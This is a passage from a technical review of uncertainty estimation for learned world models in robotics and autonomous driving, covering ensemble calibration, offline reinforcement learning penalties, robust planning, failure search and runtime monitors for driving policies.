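The released code also averages the five predictions at every step and gives this average to all the members as their next input, which keeps pulling their predictions back together. If one member predicts that the robot is tipping left and another that it is tipping right, their average is an upright robot, and both start the next step from there. Singh instead let each member continue from its own predictions, and also trained new ensembles with and without a shared trunk.

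| Ensemble | Errors within one standard deviation over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Released model, average fed back | 4.6% |
| Released model, members run separately | 33% |
| Singh's models, shared trunk, members run separately | 42% |
| Singh's models, independent members run separately | 48% |
| Correct value for normally distributed errors | 68% |

Running the ensemble members separately made the largest difference. Independent members added only about six percentage points and were still overconfident. Some of the error may come from a weakness that all the models share, which comparing them cannot detect.

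The model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too small because of its training loss. During training, the code draws a random prediction μ + σz, where μ is the predicted mean, σ the predicted standard deviation and z a standard normal random number, and penalises its squared distance from the recorded value y. The average penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is lowest when σ is zero, however noisy the robot's movements are. Li and colleagues had interpreted the low σ as a sign that the robot's environment contained little randomness, but the loss would have pushed σ towards zero in any environment. Their policy training did not use σ, so this fault did not affect the penalty.

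Singh also tried multiplying the disagreement by a separate factor for each prediction length, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth. After this rescaling, close to 68% of errors fell within one standard deviation, as expected for a normal distribution. But over 100 steps, only 84% fell within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. For a vehicle, those are the errors most likely to cause a collision. On episodes that Singh's own models had not seen in training, the rescaling gave mixed results.

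The study covers one robot, one gait and a small dataset, and Singh did not train a policy, so it does not show how much the wrong scale matters in practice. Li and colleagues succeeded on the real robot, which suggests that a good ranking can be enough for a penalty, though not for a safety margin.

### Traffic futures that the models leave out

A driving model can also misjudge how much traffic varies. It should generate each possible future about as often as that future really occurs. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven driving video models and four general ones do this.

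Each recorded situation has only one real future, which is not enough to tell how likely that future was. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ranks. Suppose a model generates 16 futures, and we measure the gap to the car ahead after four seconds in each. If the model's probabilities are right, the real gap is equally likely to take any of the 17 places from smallest to largest, by the same argument as in conformal prediction. The probability that it comes first or last, and so falls outside the range of the other 16, is 2/17, or 11.8%. This probability is the same however predictable the traffic is, so the researchers could combine results from many different scenes.

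The researchers used 200 test recordings from Argoverse 2, a dataset of drives in US cities. The models received up to two seconds of front-camera video and generated the next six seconds. The same software measured both the real and generated videos. Depending on the scene, it measured the gap to the car ahead, the position of a car in the next lane or of an oncoming vehicle, or the distance the camera car had travelled. The researchers finalized the main analysis before they measured any test video.

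The real outcome fell outside all 16 generated futures in 28% to 61% of cases. The table shows six of the eleven models. The *spread ratio* is the average distance between two generated futures divided by the average distance from a generated future to the real one. It should be 1, and a lower value means the generated futures are closer to one another than to the real future.

| Model | Real outcome outside all 16 futures | Spread ratio |
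|---|---|---|
| Orbis 2 | 28.0% | 0.76 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.5% | 0.70 |
| Wan2.1-VACE | 40.6% | 0.66 |
| Epona | 49.5% | 0.57 |
| Vista | 51.2% | 0.49 |
| DriveLaW-Video | 61.2% | 0.42 |
| Correct probabilities | 11.8% | 1 |

Orbis 2 and Cosmos3-Nano missed about equally in both directions, so their predicted futures were roughly centred but too similar to one another. Epona's and Vista's futures were mainly shifted in one direction, with Epona tending to place the car ahead too far away and Vista too close. The largest shifts were in the camera car's own motion. In five models, these shifts reached their full size within 0.8 seconds, which suggests that those models started with the wrong speed.

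Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scene in which the car ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 futures Orbis 2 generated. They chose this scene because it shows the failure, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are. But a range of futures this narrow could make a policy look safer in testing than it is. If cars brake hard in 5% of such situations and a world model generates hard braking in only 1%, a policy that follows too closely will have about a fifth as many collisions in simulation as on the road.

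This failure differs from the one with stopping distances on ice because cars braking at junctions are common in recordings, so the models had probably been trained on many examples. Their error was in the aleatoric variation, and an ensemble may not reveal it because its members could all predict the same narrow range. Inter-seed variance, one of Hansen and Wang's predictors of hallucination, could even make the model look more reliable, because a model that never generates braking would vary less between seeds than one that sometimes does.

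Some misses have causes other than misjudged variation. A model may start with the wrong speed, which better use of the past frames might correct. The models also had to guess the camera car's future actions, because the test didn't provide them. A simulator that receives the actions of the policy under test should make fewer errors about the car's own motion, and therefore about the gap to the car ahead. For most models, the miss rate for an oncoming vehicle's position after one second was closer to the expected rate, at 14% to 33%.

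Nine of the eleven models still predicted better than a baseline that ignored the scene and drew from typical outcomes, and Orbis 2's error was 56% lower than the baseline's. Larger models were not necessarily better calibrated, since Orbis 2, with 1 billion parameters, beat models with 16 and 22 billion.

A developer who generates only a few futures may not notice the problem. With two futures, even a correct model would miss the real outcome two times in three, and the eleven models missed it only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often. With 16 futures, they missed it 2.4 to 5.2 times as often as a correct model would. Liu and colleagues suggest more varied samples for the narrow models and a corrected speed for the shifted ones, but have tested neither.

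### Repairs and their limits

Wen and colleagues propose a fix for the drift reported in *Biased Dreams*. They convert the uncertainty of each imagined step into a trust value between 0 and 1 and multiply these values along the rollout. If one step has a trust of 0.4 and every other step has a trust of 1, the product stays at 0.4 from that step on. A rollout that goes from a skid back to normal driving therefore cannot regain its lost trust.

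In a test on the simulated cheetah, they discarded the 20% of imagined steps with the lowest trust. This reduced the average prediction error of the remaining steps by 32%, compared with 19% when they used only the uncertainty about each step. Much of the benefit came from discarding late steps, which tend to be less accurate anyway. When they compared only steps at the same point in a rollout, discarding those with low trust still reduced the error in all three tasks they tested, by up to 23%. These rollouts lasted only 15 steps, so it is not clear how well the method would work over the 50 steps that Berger and colleagues used. The method also depends on the model's uncertainty being high at the right step.

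Correcting the predictions themselves could be riskier. *MEND* (2026) describes a method that computes a confidence score from a predicted latent state, then adjusts the prediction to raise the score. If high confidence mainly means that a state is familiar, the adjustment could pull a rollout back towards normal driving, as the attractor does.

Disagreement can help reduce computation even when its scale is wrong. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model*, Zymla and Thiele (2026) trained a world model of the ANYmal D robot on its own rollouts, stopping each rollout once the model's uncertainty passed a threshold. It performed about as well as a model trained with fixed-length rollouts and needed roughly 72% less rollout computation. They set the threshold from the model's own uncertainty early in training, so the estimate did not have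 to match the size of the errors in physical units.

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of missing data, and they have some evidence that uncertainty estimates can help find what is missing. They used their predictors to choose which actions to try in environments the world model had never seen. With 50 new recorded runs, the model adapted almost as well as it did with data collected by people. Using this method for driving would require a safe place to try the actions, such as a test track, and it would miss any situation that the predictors wrongly treat as familiar.

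To find shared errors, engineers have to compare predictions with what actually happens. Jiménez and colleagues recommend measuring a model's bias separately on held-out data and treating its epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound. This bound is sensible but doesn't always hold, because in the linear case a large spread of starting weights makes the ensemble report too much uncertainty. *DEUP* (2021) trains a second model to predict the first one's errors directly, including errors that all the members of an ensemble would share. But the second model also needs relevant examples. If it is trained only on the small errors that the five networks make on dry roads, it may predict small errors on ice too, so engineers would have to record at least some stops on ice.

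## Using model uncertainty in training and planning

No uncertainty estimate catches every error, so developers also want a policy that still drives acceptably when its model is wrong. One way to get this is to train the policy in many simulators instead of one.

### Many simulators instead of one

Engineers usually start with *system identification*, which means measuring the real vehicle and setting the simulator's values to match. If a test car braking from 15 m/s stops in 19 metres, for example, the friction coefficient is v²/(2gd), or about 0.6. That value holds for one road on one day, and rain will change it. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator therefore draws a new value for each training run, usually from a range around the measured one. The policy does not receive the value, so it has to drive in a way that works across the range.

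Suppose the car is again approaching a stationary lorry at 15 m/s, and the real friction coefficient is 0.4, so it needs 29 metres to stop. If the coefficient ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 in training, the longest stopping distance there is 19 metres, and a policy that starts braking 20 metres from the lorry never crashes. On the real road, it hits the lorry at about 30 km/h. More training runs would not help, because none would include a road that slippery.

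Extending the friction range down to 0.05 covers the wet road and sheet ice, but then the policy has to be ready for ice everywhere. Ignoring reaction time, a policy that can see 50 metres ahead can drive at up to 71 km/h and still stop within that distance if friction is at least 0.4, but only at 25 km/h if friction might be 0.05. A policy trained on the wide range to avoid every crash would therefore drive very slowly even on dry roads. It could do better by estimating friction from how the car responded to earlier braking, if it had braked recently on the same surface. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes it as tedious to find ranges that make a policy robust enough for real hardware without making it too cautious.

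Ordinary domain randomisation maximises the average return over the range, so rare conditions count for little. Suppose 1% of training runs are icy, braking late gains 1 point on the other 99%, and a crash on ice loses 50 points. Late braking then gains 0.99 points on average and loses 0.5, so the policy brakes late and crashes on ice. *Robust*, or worst-case, training instead looks for the policy with the best result in its worst simulator:

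max over π of min over m of Jₘ(π),

where Jₘ(π) is the return of policy π in simulator m. This policy brakes early, but a single absurdly slippery simulator in the set would dictate how it drives everywhere.

Both methods can only vary what the simulator contains. The kinematic bicycle model has no friction coefficient, so randomising its parameters cannot make the car skid.

### A bicycle robot on a ramp

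In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the reality gap remained after careful randomisation. Their two-wheeled robot had to ride a slalom, jump from a ramp across a 1.2-metre gap, land on a staircase and balance on the spot in about eight seconds. A motion-capture system supplied the robot's position on an accurate map of the track, so perception errors could not explain a failure.

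The policy succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 real ones. Both real failures were falls just after landing. With only ten real runs, the 95% interval for the real success rate is wide, from about 44% to 97%. But if the true rate were 99%, there would be only a 0.4% chance of two or more falls in ten runs, so performance almost certainly was worse in reality than in simulation. The researchers had switched randomisation off for their simulated evaluations, which may have raised the simulated figure.

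During development the robot also failed in three ways that had not appeared in simulation. When it took the turn before the ramp too fast, it slipped off and fell into the gap. When it took the ramp too fast, it flew over the staircase and landed too hard on the flat ground. When it was too slow, its rear wheel struck the edge of the stairs. The simulated robot could carry on after that last impact, but on the real one it burst tyres and broke rims and even carbon frames. Jenelten and colleagues spent several months adjusting the randomisation and the track to get a policy that avoided these failures and still cleared the gap.

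The researchers also expect more robust policies to be slower. A policy specialised for a reconstructed mountain-bike trail averaged 9.8 m/s in simulation and finished 89% of its runs, but they did not expect it to work on the real robot. A more general policy rode the real trail at an average of 3.26 m/s. The two policies differ in more than robustness, so the threefold difference in speed only roughly indicates how much robustness slows a policy down.

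### Subtracting doubt from the reward

A learned world model has no list of physical values to randomise, but it can come with an uncertainty estimate. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use this estimate to change the reward. Their setting is *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. The method replaces the reward r with

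r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is the model's uncertainty about what follows action a in state s, and λ sets how much doubt costs. Training goes as follows:

1. Train the world model on the recordings.
2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy drive inside the model for a few steps.
3. Subtract λu from the reward at each step.
4. Update the policy on these steps together with the recorded ones, then return to step 2.

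In the lorry example, suppose the recordings contain many early, gentle stops and very few late, hard ones:

| Choice | Reward | Uncertainty | Penalised reward, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake late and hard | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Brake early and gently | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The policy brakes late without the penalty and early with λ = 1, switching at λ = 0.8. If the uncertainties were 6.6 times too small, as the one-step disagreement was in Singh's test of a walking robot's model, λ would have to exceed 5.3 for the policy to brake early.

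Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return in the model can be a lower bound on the real return. They first write the model's overestimate as a sum of one-step mistakes:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Σ γᵗ E[G(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here G is the true value of the states the model predicts minus the true value of the states that would really follow. The average runs over the policy's driving inside the model. Nobody can compute G, because it depends on the true value of each state. But if c·u is at least as large as |G| for every state and action, setting λ = γc subtracts at least as much from the return as the model could have added, so the policy's real return is no lower than its penalised return.

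The guarantee therefore depends entirely on u bounding the true error. Yu and colleagues assume this in the proof, but in practice they use the learned model's predicted variance as a heuristic. Where all five networks make the same wrong prediction about ice, u is close to zero and the bound fails. A predicted variance can also include aleatoric uncertainty, so a policy may lose reward for approaching an amber light, however well the model predicts the range of outcomes there. Ensemble disagreement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the typical choice for methods of this kind, avoids that problem but can still miss errors that the networks share.

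The λ in the proof is also too large to use in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a state's value can be anywhere from 0 to 100, so if u is the share of probability that the model assigns wrongly, λ is 99. An error of 1% then reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, nearly the maximum reward. Developers instead tune λ, so they need a way to judge the resulting policies that doesn't rely on the model.

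Yu and colleagues found that the penalty improved results on standard simulated tasks and on two tasks that required behaviour absent from the recordings. Li and colleagues used a version of this penalty for their four-legged robot.

### Ending rollouts where the model is unsure

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a detector to label each pair of state and action as known or unknown. The simulation follows the learned model's predictions for known pairs, but an unknown pair sends the simulated car into a *halt state*, where it stays permanently and receives a penalty at every step.

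The guarantee requires the model's error to be at most α for every known pair. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99, α = 0.001, and the model has the right starting states, a policy's return in this pessimistic model can exceed its real return by at most about 20 points, out of a possible range of 200. The learned policy may still be far from the best one if the best one soon reaches unknown pairs. In practice, the detector has to rely on something like ensemble disagreement, which cannot guarantee that the error stays within α.

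MOPO's gradual penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps to reach somewhere familiar, while MOReL would end the simulated run at the first uncertain step. If runs always end when they reach snow, the policy learns to avoid snow but gets no practice driving in it, which it may need to do if snow starts to fall partway through a journey.

Developers can also keep rollouts short. MBPO, the method Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), starts many rollouts from recorded states and runs each for only a few steps. Errors have little time to grow, and the policy still practises every part of a drive because the starting points are spread along the recordings. Their theoretical analysis alone implied that real data would always be better than model data. They could justify short rollouts only after adding a measurement of how well the model generalised to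 new policies.

A fixed rollout length is too long in unfamiliar places and too short in familiar ones, so *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length to the model's uncertainty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that cutting a rollout short in this way is equivalent to halting it if the halt state has a reward of zero. A reward of zero does not always deter the policy from entering uncertain states. If a car loses a point for every second it waits behind a bus, ending the rollout stops the losses, and the policy could learn to seek out uncertainty.

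Infoprop, from *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ends a rollout when the uncertainty of one step is too high or when the total over all its steps is. For example, if the limits are 0.5 for a step and 2 for the total, a rollout with an uncertainty of 0.1 at each step can run for 20 steps, while one that reaches a step with an uncertainty of 0.6 ends there. As with Wen and colleagues' trust values, later familiar steps cannot offset an earlier uncertain one.

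Infoprop also combines the ensemble's predictions differently. Many methods pick one network at random for each step, which adds the networks' disagreement to the rollout as if it were real variation on the road. In the five-network example, this would raise the variance of stopping distances on the wet road from 4 to 37.8. Infoprop merges the five predictions into one estimate, giving more weight to the more certain networks, and tracks their disagreement separately. This works if the networks' errors roughly cancel and their estimates of real variation are sound, as the paper assumes. In the example, the merged estimate of stopping distance would still be more than six metres too short.

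Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a small self-balancing unicycle robot trained with Infoprop learned to race better than a conventional planning controller after 11 minutes of real driving. The robot could keep collecting data under its latest policy, so model errors that the policy exploited showed up in the next round of training, which can't happen when a policy is trained only on old recordings.

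### Scoring a plan by its harshest critic

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used uncertainty while the car was driving, to choose between plans. They considered domain randomisation impractical for driving, because the simulator would have to cover every kind of scene in advance. Their method, *robust imitative planning* (RIP), trains an ensemble on recordings of an expert driver. Each network k gives a score log qₖ(y | x), which is higher the more likely the expert would be to drive path y in scene x. The car then follows the path

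y\* = arg max over y of min over k of log qₖ(y | x),

which means the path whose lowest score is highest. A milder version uses the average score.

Suppose three networks score a path that cuts straight across a roundabout at −1, −1 and −9, and all three score a slow path around it at −4. A planner using only the first network would cut across. So would a planner using the average score, which is −3.7 for cutting across and −4 for the slow path. A planner using the worst-case rule would take the slow path, because one network rates cutting across as very unlike what the expert would do.

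On the recorded drives in nuScenes, RIP's plans were closer to the paths actually driven than those of the methods it was compared with. In Boston, the average distance from the driven path was 3.29 metres with RIP's worst-case rule and 3.64 metres with a single network of the same kind. The test was open-loop, and the researchers could not ensure that its scenes were unfamiliar.

They built a closed-loop benchmark called CARNOVEL for that purpose. The policies learned from a rule-based driver in one CARLA town, then had to handle hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles, all of which that town lacks. The table gives success rates.

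| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The method in the best-score row also uses an ensemble, but it rates each path by the highest score any network gives it. It did no better overall than a single network, so the benefit came from how RIP combined the scores, not just from having several networks. The differences on unusual turns are within the margin of error, while those on roundabouts are clearer. Averaging the scores did about as well as using the worst one, so the extra caution added little. A success rate of 42% still means that the car failed at most roundabouts. If none of the networks has learned how to drive around one, even the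 path with the best worst-case score may be bad.

For such cases, Filos and colleagues added online adaptation in a version called AdaRIP. The spread of the networks' scores for the chosen path had proved a useful signal four seconds before crashes. When this spread passes a threshold, the car asks an expert for a path, follows it, and updates the networks with the new example. AdaRIP resembles DAgger, except that the expert answers only when the networks disagree. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of examples. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which can answer instantly. The researchers left two problems open. The networks may forget old skills as they learn new ones, and they need many examples.

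Driving models have since grown much larger, so running several of them in a car takes a lot of computing power. Some later work still makes the worst-case choice, but does so across the possible futures that a single model predicts.

### Searching a world model for bad outcomes

A video world model can produce many futures for the same action, and a dangerous one may be rare among them. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for it. Their world models turn random noise into video, so the choice of noise decides which future appears. For each action a, the method looks for the noise ε that leads to the worst outcome, and then prefers the action whose worst outcome is least bad:

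a\* = arg min over a of max over ε of C(a, ε).

The cost C comes mainly from a vision-language model's yes-or-no answer to a question about the generated video, such as whether a collision occurs. The method adjusts the noise step by step to make "yes" more likely. A second term keeps the noise statistically similar to the noise used to train the world model. Without it, the search would drift to unfamiliar noise and the video would show impossible events. In a toy problem with a car whose steering sometimes reversed, the search found most of the possible crashes, but without the second term it also produced many impossible ones.

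On robot-arm tasks, the world model reproduced 54% of real failures with random sampling and 94% with search. The researchers then trained a policy on successful demonstrations, but gave a tenth of the usual weight to any that failed in the video found by the search, since those may have succeeded by luck. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

There is less evidence for driving. With the driving model Vista, the search produced requested events such as collisions more reliably than random sampling did with the same computing budget, but Seo and colleagues did not use the search to train a driving policy. They had first trained Vista further on data that included collisions, which the original model could not produce even when steered. The search would therefore not help when the car ahead brakes in reality but in none of a model's imagined futures. The search can also raise the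 vision-language model's score without meaningfully changing the video. Each imagined future takes several minutes to compute, so the method is too slow to use in a moving car.

### Repairing the model

*RENEW* corrects the world model itself. The method generates pairs of short predictions and asks a judge which of the two is more physically plausible. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities that the model gives the two predictions, it treats

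1/(1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

as the probability that the judge prefers the first, and training adjusts the model to agree with the judge's answers. The question has to be about realism. In a maze, a judge asked which run is better might choose the one that reaches the exit by passing through a wall.

Each comparison provides little information, so learning small puzzle worlds from scratch took about a million of them to reach errors similar to or lower than those from training on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model, with most questions about states where an ensemble's predictions differ. In 10 by 10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. In 20 by 20 mazes, the advantage was smaller, at 94.9% against 93.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model,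 while evenly spread questions made it worse.

A program that knew the right answers did the judging in all these tests, so it is unclear how well people would judge. The method aims only at obvious violations, such as a car passing through a lorry, which people would easily notice. They would probably not notice a car stopping in 14 metres instead of 29.

### Practising on the policy's own failures

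*World Engine* (2026), whose researchers also tested it with Huawei, finds harmful situations by checking where a driving policy fails. It first trains the policy by imitation and runs its plans against recorded traffic. Where a plan causes a collision or takes the car off the road, the method rebuilds the scene with Gaussian splatting. A learned traffic model then produces variations in which, for example, another car cuts in earlier or hesitates. Reinforcement learning trains the policy in these scenes, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the simulator, but the method does not estimate where the simulator is wrong.

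The researchers tested several versions on rare, dangerous four-second scenes from nuPlan that were excluded from the original training. A run succeeds if the car neither collides nor leaves the road.

| Further training | Success | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Common recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Rare recordings | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Replays of synthetic rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
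| Practice without the traffic model | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full method | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Training on synthetic replays achieved nearly the same success rate as the full method, but progress fell by almost a third. That policy seems to have avoided collisions largely by driving more cautiously, which would not be clear from the success rate alone. The full method kept progress at its original level and also outperformed a policy trained by imitation on twice as many scenes. However, the test used the same kind of simulator as the training, so some of the gain could come from behavior that only works there.

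The researchers also applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, whose original policy had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. In Huawei's own simulator, collisions fell by 45.5% in 643 tests with cars cutting in and by 24.1% at junctions, and collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% in 10,986 ordinary tests. On about 200 kilometres of road in Shanghai, the old policy needed one intervention and the new policy needed none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 200 kilometres without an intervention is only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the policy needs fewer than one intervention every 67 kilometres.

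World Engine cannot find types of failure that are absent from the recordings, and its images get worse as the car leaves the recorded path. Repeating the whole cycle also tended to destabilise the small policy used in the nuPlan tests, so developers cannot yet rely on repeated rounds to keep removing failures.

### The cost of caution, and what to record next

Penalties and halts keep the policy away from situations where the model is uncertain. If the policy never enters those situations, it collects no data there, and the model stays uncertain. RENEW raises a similar objection, that pessimism gives up the ability to go beyond the recordings, which is a main reason for learning a model.

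*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) aims to expand the known region during training. A learned safety filter checks each action and, if it could lead to a failure or into uncertain territory, replaces it with the closest acceptable one. The policy explores the real system with this filter in place, and the new data improve the model, so the next filter permits more actions. The method was tested on two simulated tasks. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, it had at most one failure in each training run, and on both tasks it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the other methods. An Infoprop method without the filter earned higher returns on both tasks. On the more complex task, a two-legged walker, the filtered method's performance stalled, apparently because the known region expanded too slowly.

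Developers can also add λu to the reward instead of subtracting it, which steers a policy towards situations where the model's uncertainty is highest. This is reasonable in a simulator or on a closed track. For public roads, developers can leave the policy unchanged and use uncertainty to choose training data, either by having people drive where uncertainty is high or by selecting those moments from a fleet's recordings.

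When developers use uncertainty to choose new recordings, they should use only epistemic uncertainty. If they select by total variance, they will keep collecting recordings of amber lights. Selecting by disagreement between the networks avoids this but misses errors that the networks share, so some of the new recordings have to come from other sources, such as a random sample of drives or the places where the policy has already failed.

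## Detecting unfamiliar situations while driving

Even with better training and more cautious planning, a policy still handles some situations badly, so developers also want a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks the policy as it drives and warns when it may be unreliable. If a burst water main has flooded a street and hidden the lane markings, the monitor may have only a second or two to issue a warning, and it has no correct action to compare with the policy's.

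### From a signal to a warning

A monitor reads a signal, such as the camera image, the policy's internal features or its planned path. At each step it turns the signal into a score, which should be higher when the policy is less trustworthy. It then usually smooths the score over time and warns when the result passes a threshold.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on robot policies, defines the detection time T as the first step at which the score exceeds the threshold, or infinity if it never does. Engineers want T to be infinite on every successful run and as small as possible on every failed one. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings of real failures but also more false warnings. Longer runs are also more likely to produce a false warning. If 0.1% of normal frames exceed the threshold at random, a one-minute run at ten frames a second has a 45% chance of at least one false warning.

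Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, give a complete example. Every 100 milliseconds, a small language model reads a text description of nearby traffic and guesses what another road user intends to do. The score is high if the model is unsure or if its guess conflicts with the car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor smooths it with

new smoothed score = 0.7 × old smoothed score + 0.3 × latest score.

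A warning starts when the smoothed score reaches 0.35 and ends only when it falls below 0.25, so that the warning doesn't flicker on and off. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 for a single step, the smoothed score peaks at 0.30 and there is no warning. If the score stays at 1, the smoothed score reaches 0.51 on the second step and the warning starts. Ignoring one-step glitches therefore delays a real warning by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 54 km/h travels 1.5 metres.

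An earlier version of Xu and Sankar's system counted "uncertain" as half a conflict and gave nine false warnings in 5.9 minutes of normal driving. Xu and Sankar stopped counting uncertainty as conflict, added a separate, lower threshold for ending a warning, and recalibrated the upper one. These changes reduced the false warnings to two in the same 5.9 minutes (from 1.54 to 0.341 a minute). They tested detection on video of only five real incidents, with a stand-in for the original planner. In a separate test on recorded traffic, a simple geometric rule detected more than three times as many conflicts as the language model at the same false-positive rate.

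### What a monitor can measure

An early monitor for learned driving, SelfOracle, used *image reconstruction error*. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe how it works. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. If it has trained only on sunny roads, it will probably rebuild a snowy one badly. The score is

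e = (1/WHC) Σ (x − x′)²,

where x and x′ are the original and rebuilt pixel values, W and H are the image's width and height, and C is the number of colour channels. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and set the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate, such as one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

SelfOracle was tested in 72 runs of a driving simulator from the online-course company Udacity, with added darkness, rain and snow that the driving networks had not met in training. It predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. Weather and darkness change most of the image, which suits a method based on average reconstruction error. A pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 tall covers only about 0.5% of a 320 by 160 pixel image, so the average error might hardly change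 even if the autoencoder left the pedestrian out. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives another objection, that SelfOracle's score does not depend on how the driving network processes the image, since its only link to that network is their shared training data.

*Feature distance* uses the policy's own internal features. The Mahalanobis distance compares them with a single average, which can be misleading if the training data form several groups. Suppose a feature for brightness is close to 0.2 at night and 0.8 by day, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. A murky tunnel at 0.5 is exactly at the overall average, although it is six standard deviations from both groups. A mixture of Gaussians avoids this problem by fitting a separate bell curve to each group:

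s(x) = −ln Σ wⱼ N(φ(x); mⱼ, Σⱼ).

Here φ(x) stands for the features of input x, and wⱼ, mⱼ and Σⱼ are the weight, mean and covariance of group j. With two equally common groups, the score is −1.4 for a typical night image and 15.9 for the tunnel.

*Energy scores* apply to networks that choose among classes, such as the colours of a traffic light. The network gives each class a number zᵢ, called a logit. The usual confidence depends only on the differences between logits, whereas the energy,

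E = −ln Σ exp(zᵢ),

also depends on their overall level. Suppose the logits for red, amber and green are 10, 0 and 0 for a clear red light, and 1, −9 and −9 for a red balloon. The network is 99.99% confident of red in both cases, but the energy is −10 for the light and −1 for the balloon. A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. A policy that outputs a path directly has no such logits. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that researchers designed most detectors of unfamiliar inputs for classifying images.

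*Policy uncertainty* can come from an ensemble or from dropout sampling. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, use dropout with five runs of the policy and compute

H(average of the πₖ) − average of H(πₖ),

where πₖ gives the probability of each action in run k, and H is the entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread. If every run gives braking and driving on a 50% chance each, the two terms are equal and the difference is zero. If half the runs are certain of braking and the other half of driving on, the difference is 0.69. The average probabilities are the same in both cases, but only in the second do the runs disagree. Marvi and colleagues add a second term for how much the runs differ in the return they expect.

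*Plan consistency* compares successive plans. If the policy plans to pass a parked van on the left and a tenth of a second later plans to pass it on the right, each plan may be safe, but a car that keeps switching could hit the van. The score can be the average distance between the positions two successive plans give for the same moments. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses such erratic changes as one sign of failure, because checks on single inputs and outputs can miss errors that build up over several steps. The method cannot detect a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that keeps planning to drive through a wall with a road painted on it.

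A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict failures from the policy's internal features. It can learn which features matter, while a distance score flags any departure from the training data, even a harmless one. But a probe needs examples of failures, and it may miss kinds of failure that those examples don't include.

### Unusual, wrong or dangerous

A monitor may be testing whether the input is unusual, whether the policy is wrong or whether harm is near. These often have different answers:

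| Situation | Unusual input? | Policy wrong? | Harm near? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carnival float stands beside the road, and the car passes it correctly | Yes | No | No |
| On a familiar street, the policy drives through a red light at an empty junction | No | Yes | No |
| On a familiar street, a child runs out and the policy brakes as hard as it can | No | No | Yes |

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch the model's errors rather than whether they catch unusual inputs. In one of its examples, a network that classifies small photographs is right on 93.7% of the original images and on 80.4% when they are twice as bright. If a test had equal numbers of original and brightened images, a monitor that perfectly separated the two would reject every brightened image and accept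 every original. Four-fifths of its rejections would throw away a correct answer, and it would miss nearly a quarter of all the errors because the network gets 6.3% of the originals wrong.

In a comparison of six monitors on two networks and 27 sets of unusual images, very good detection of these images could give a false impression of safety and did not show which monitor was best at catching errors.

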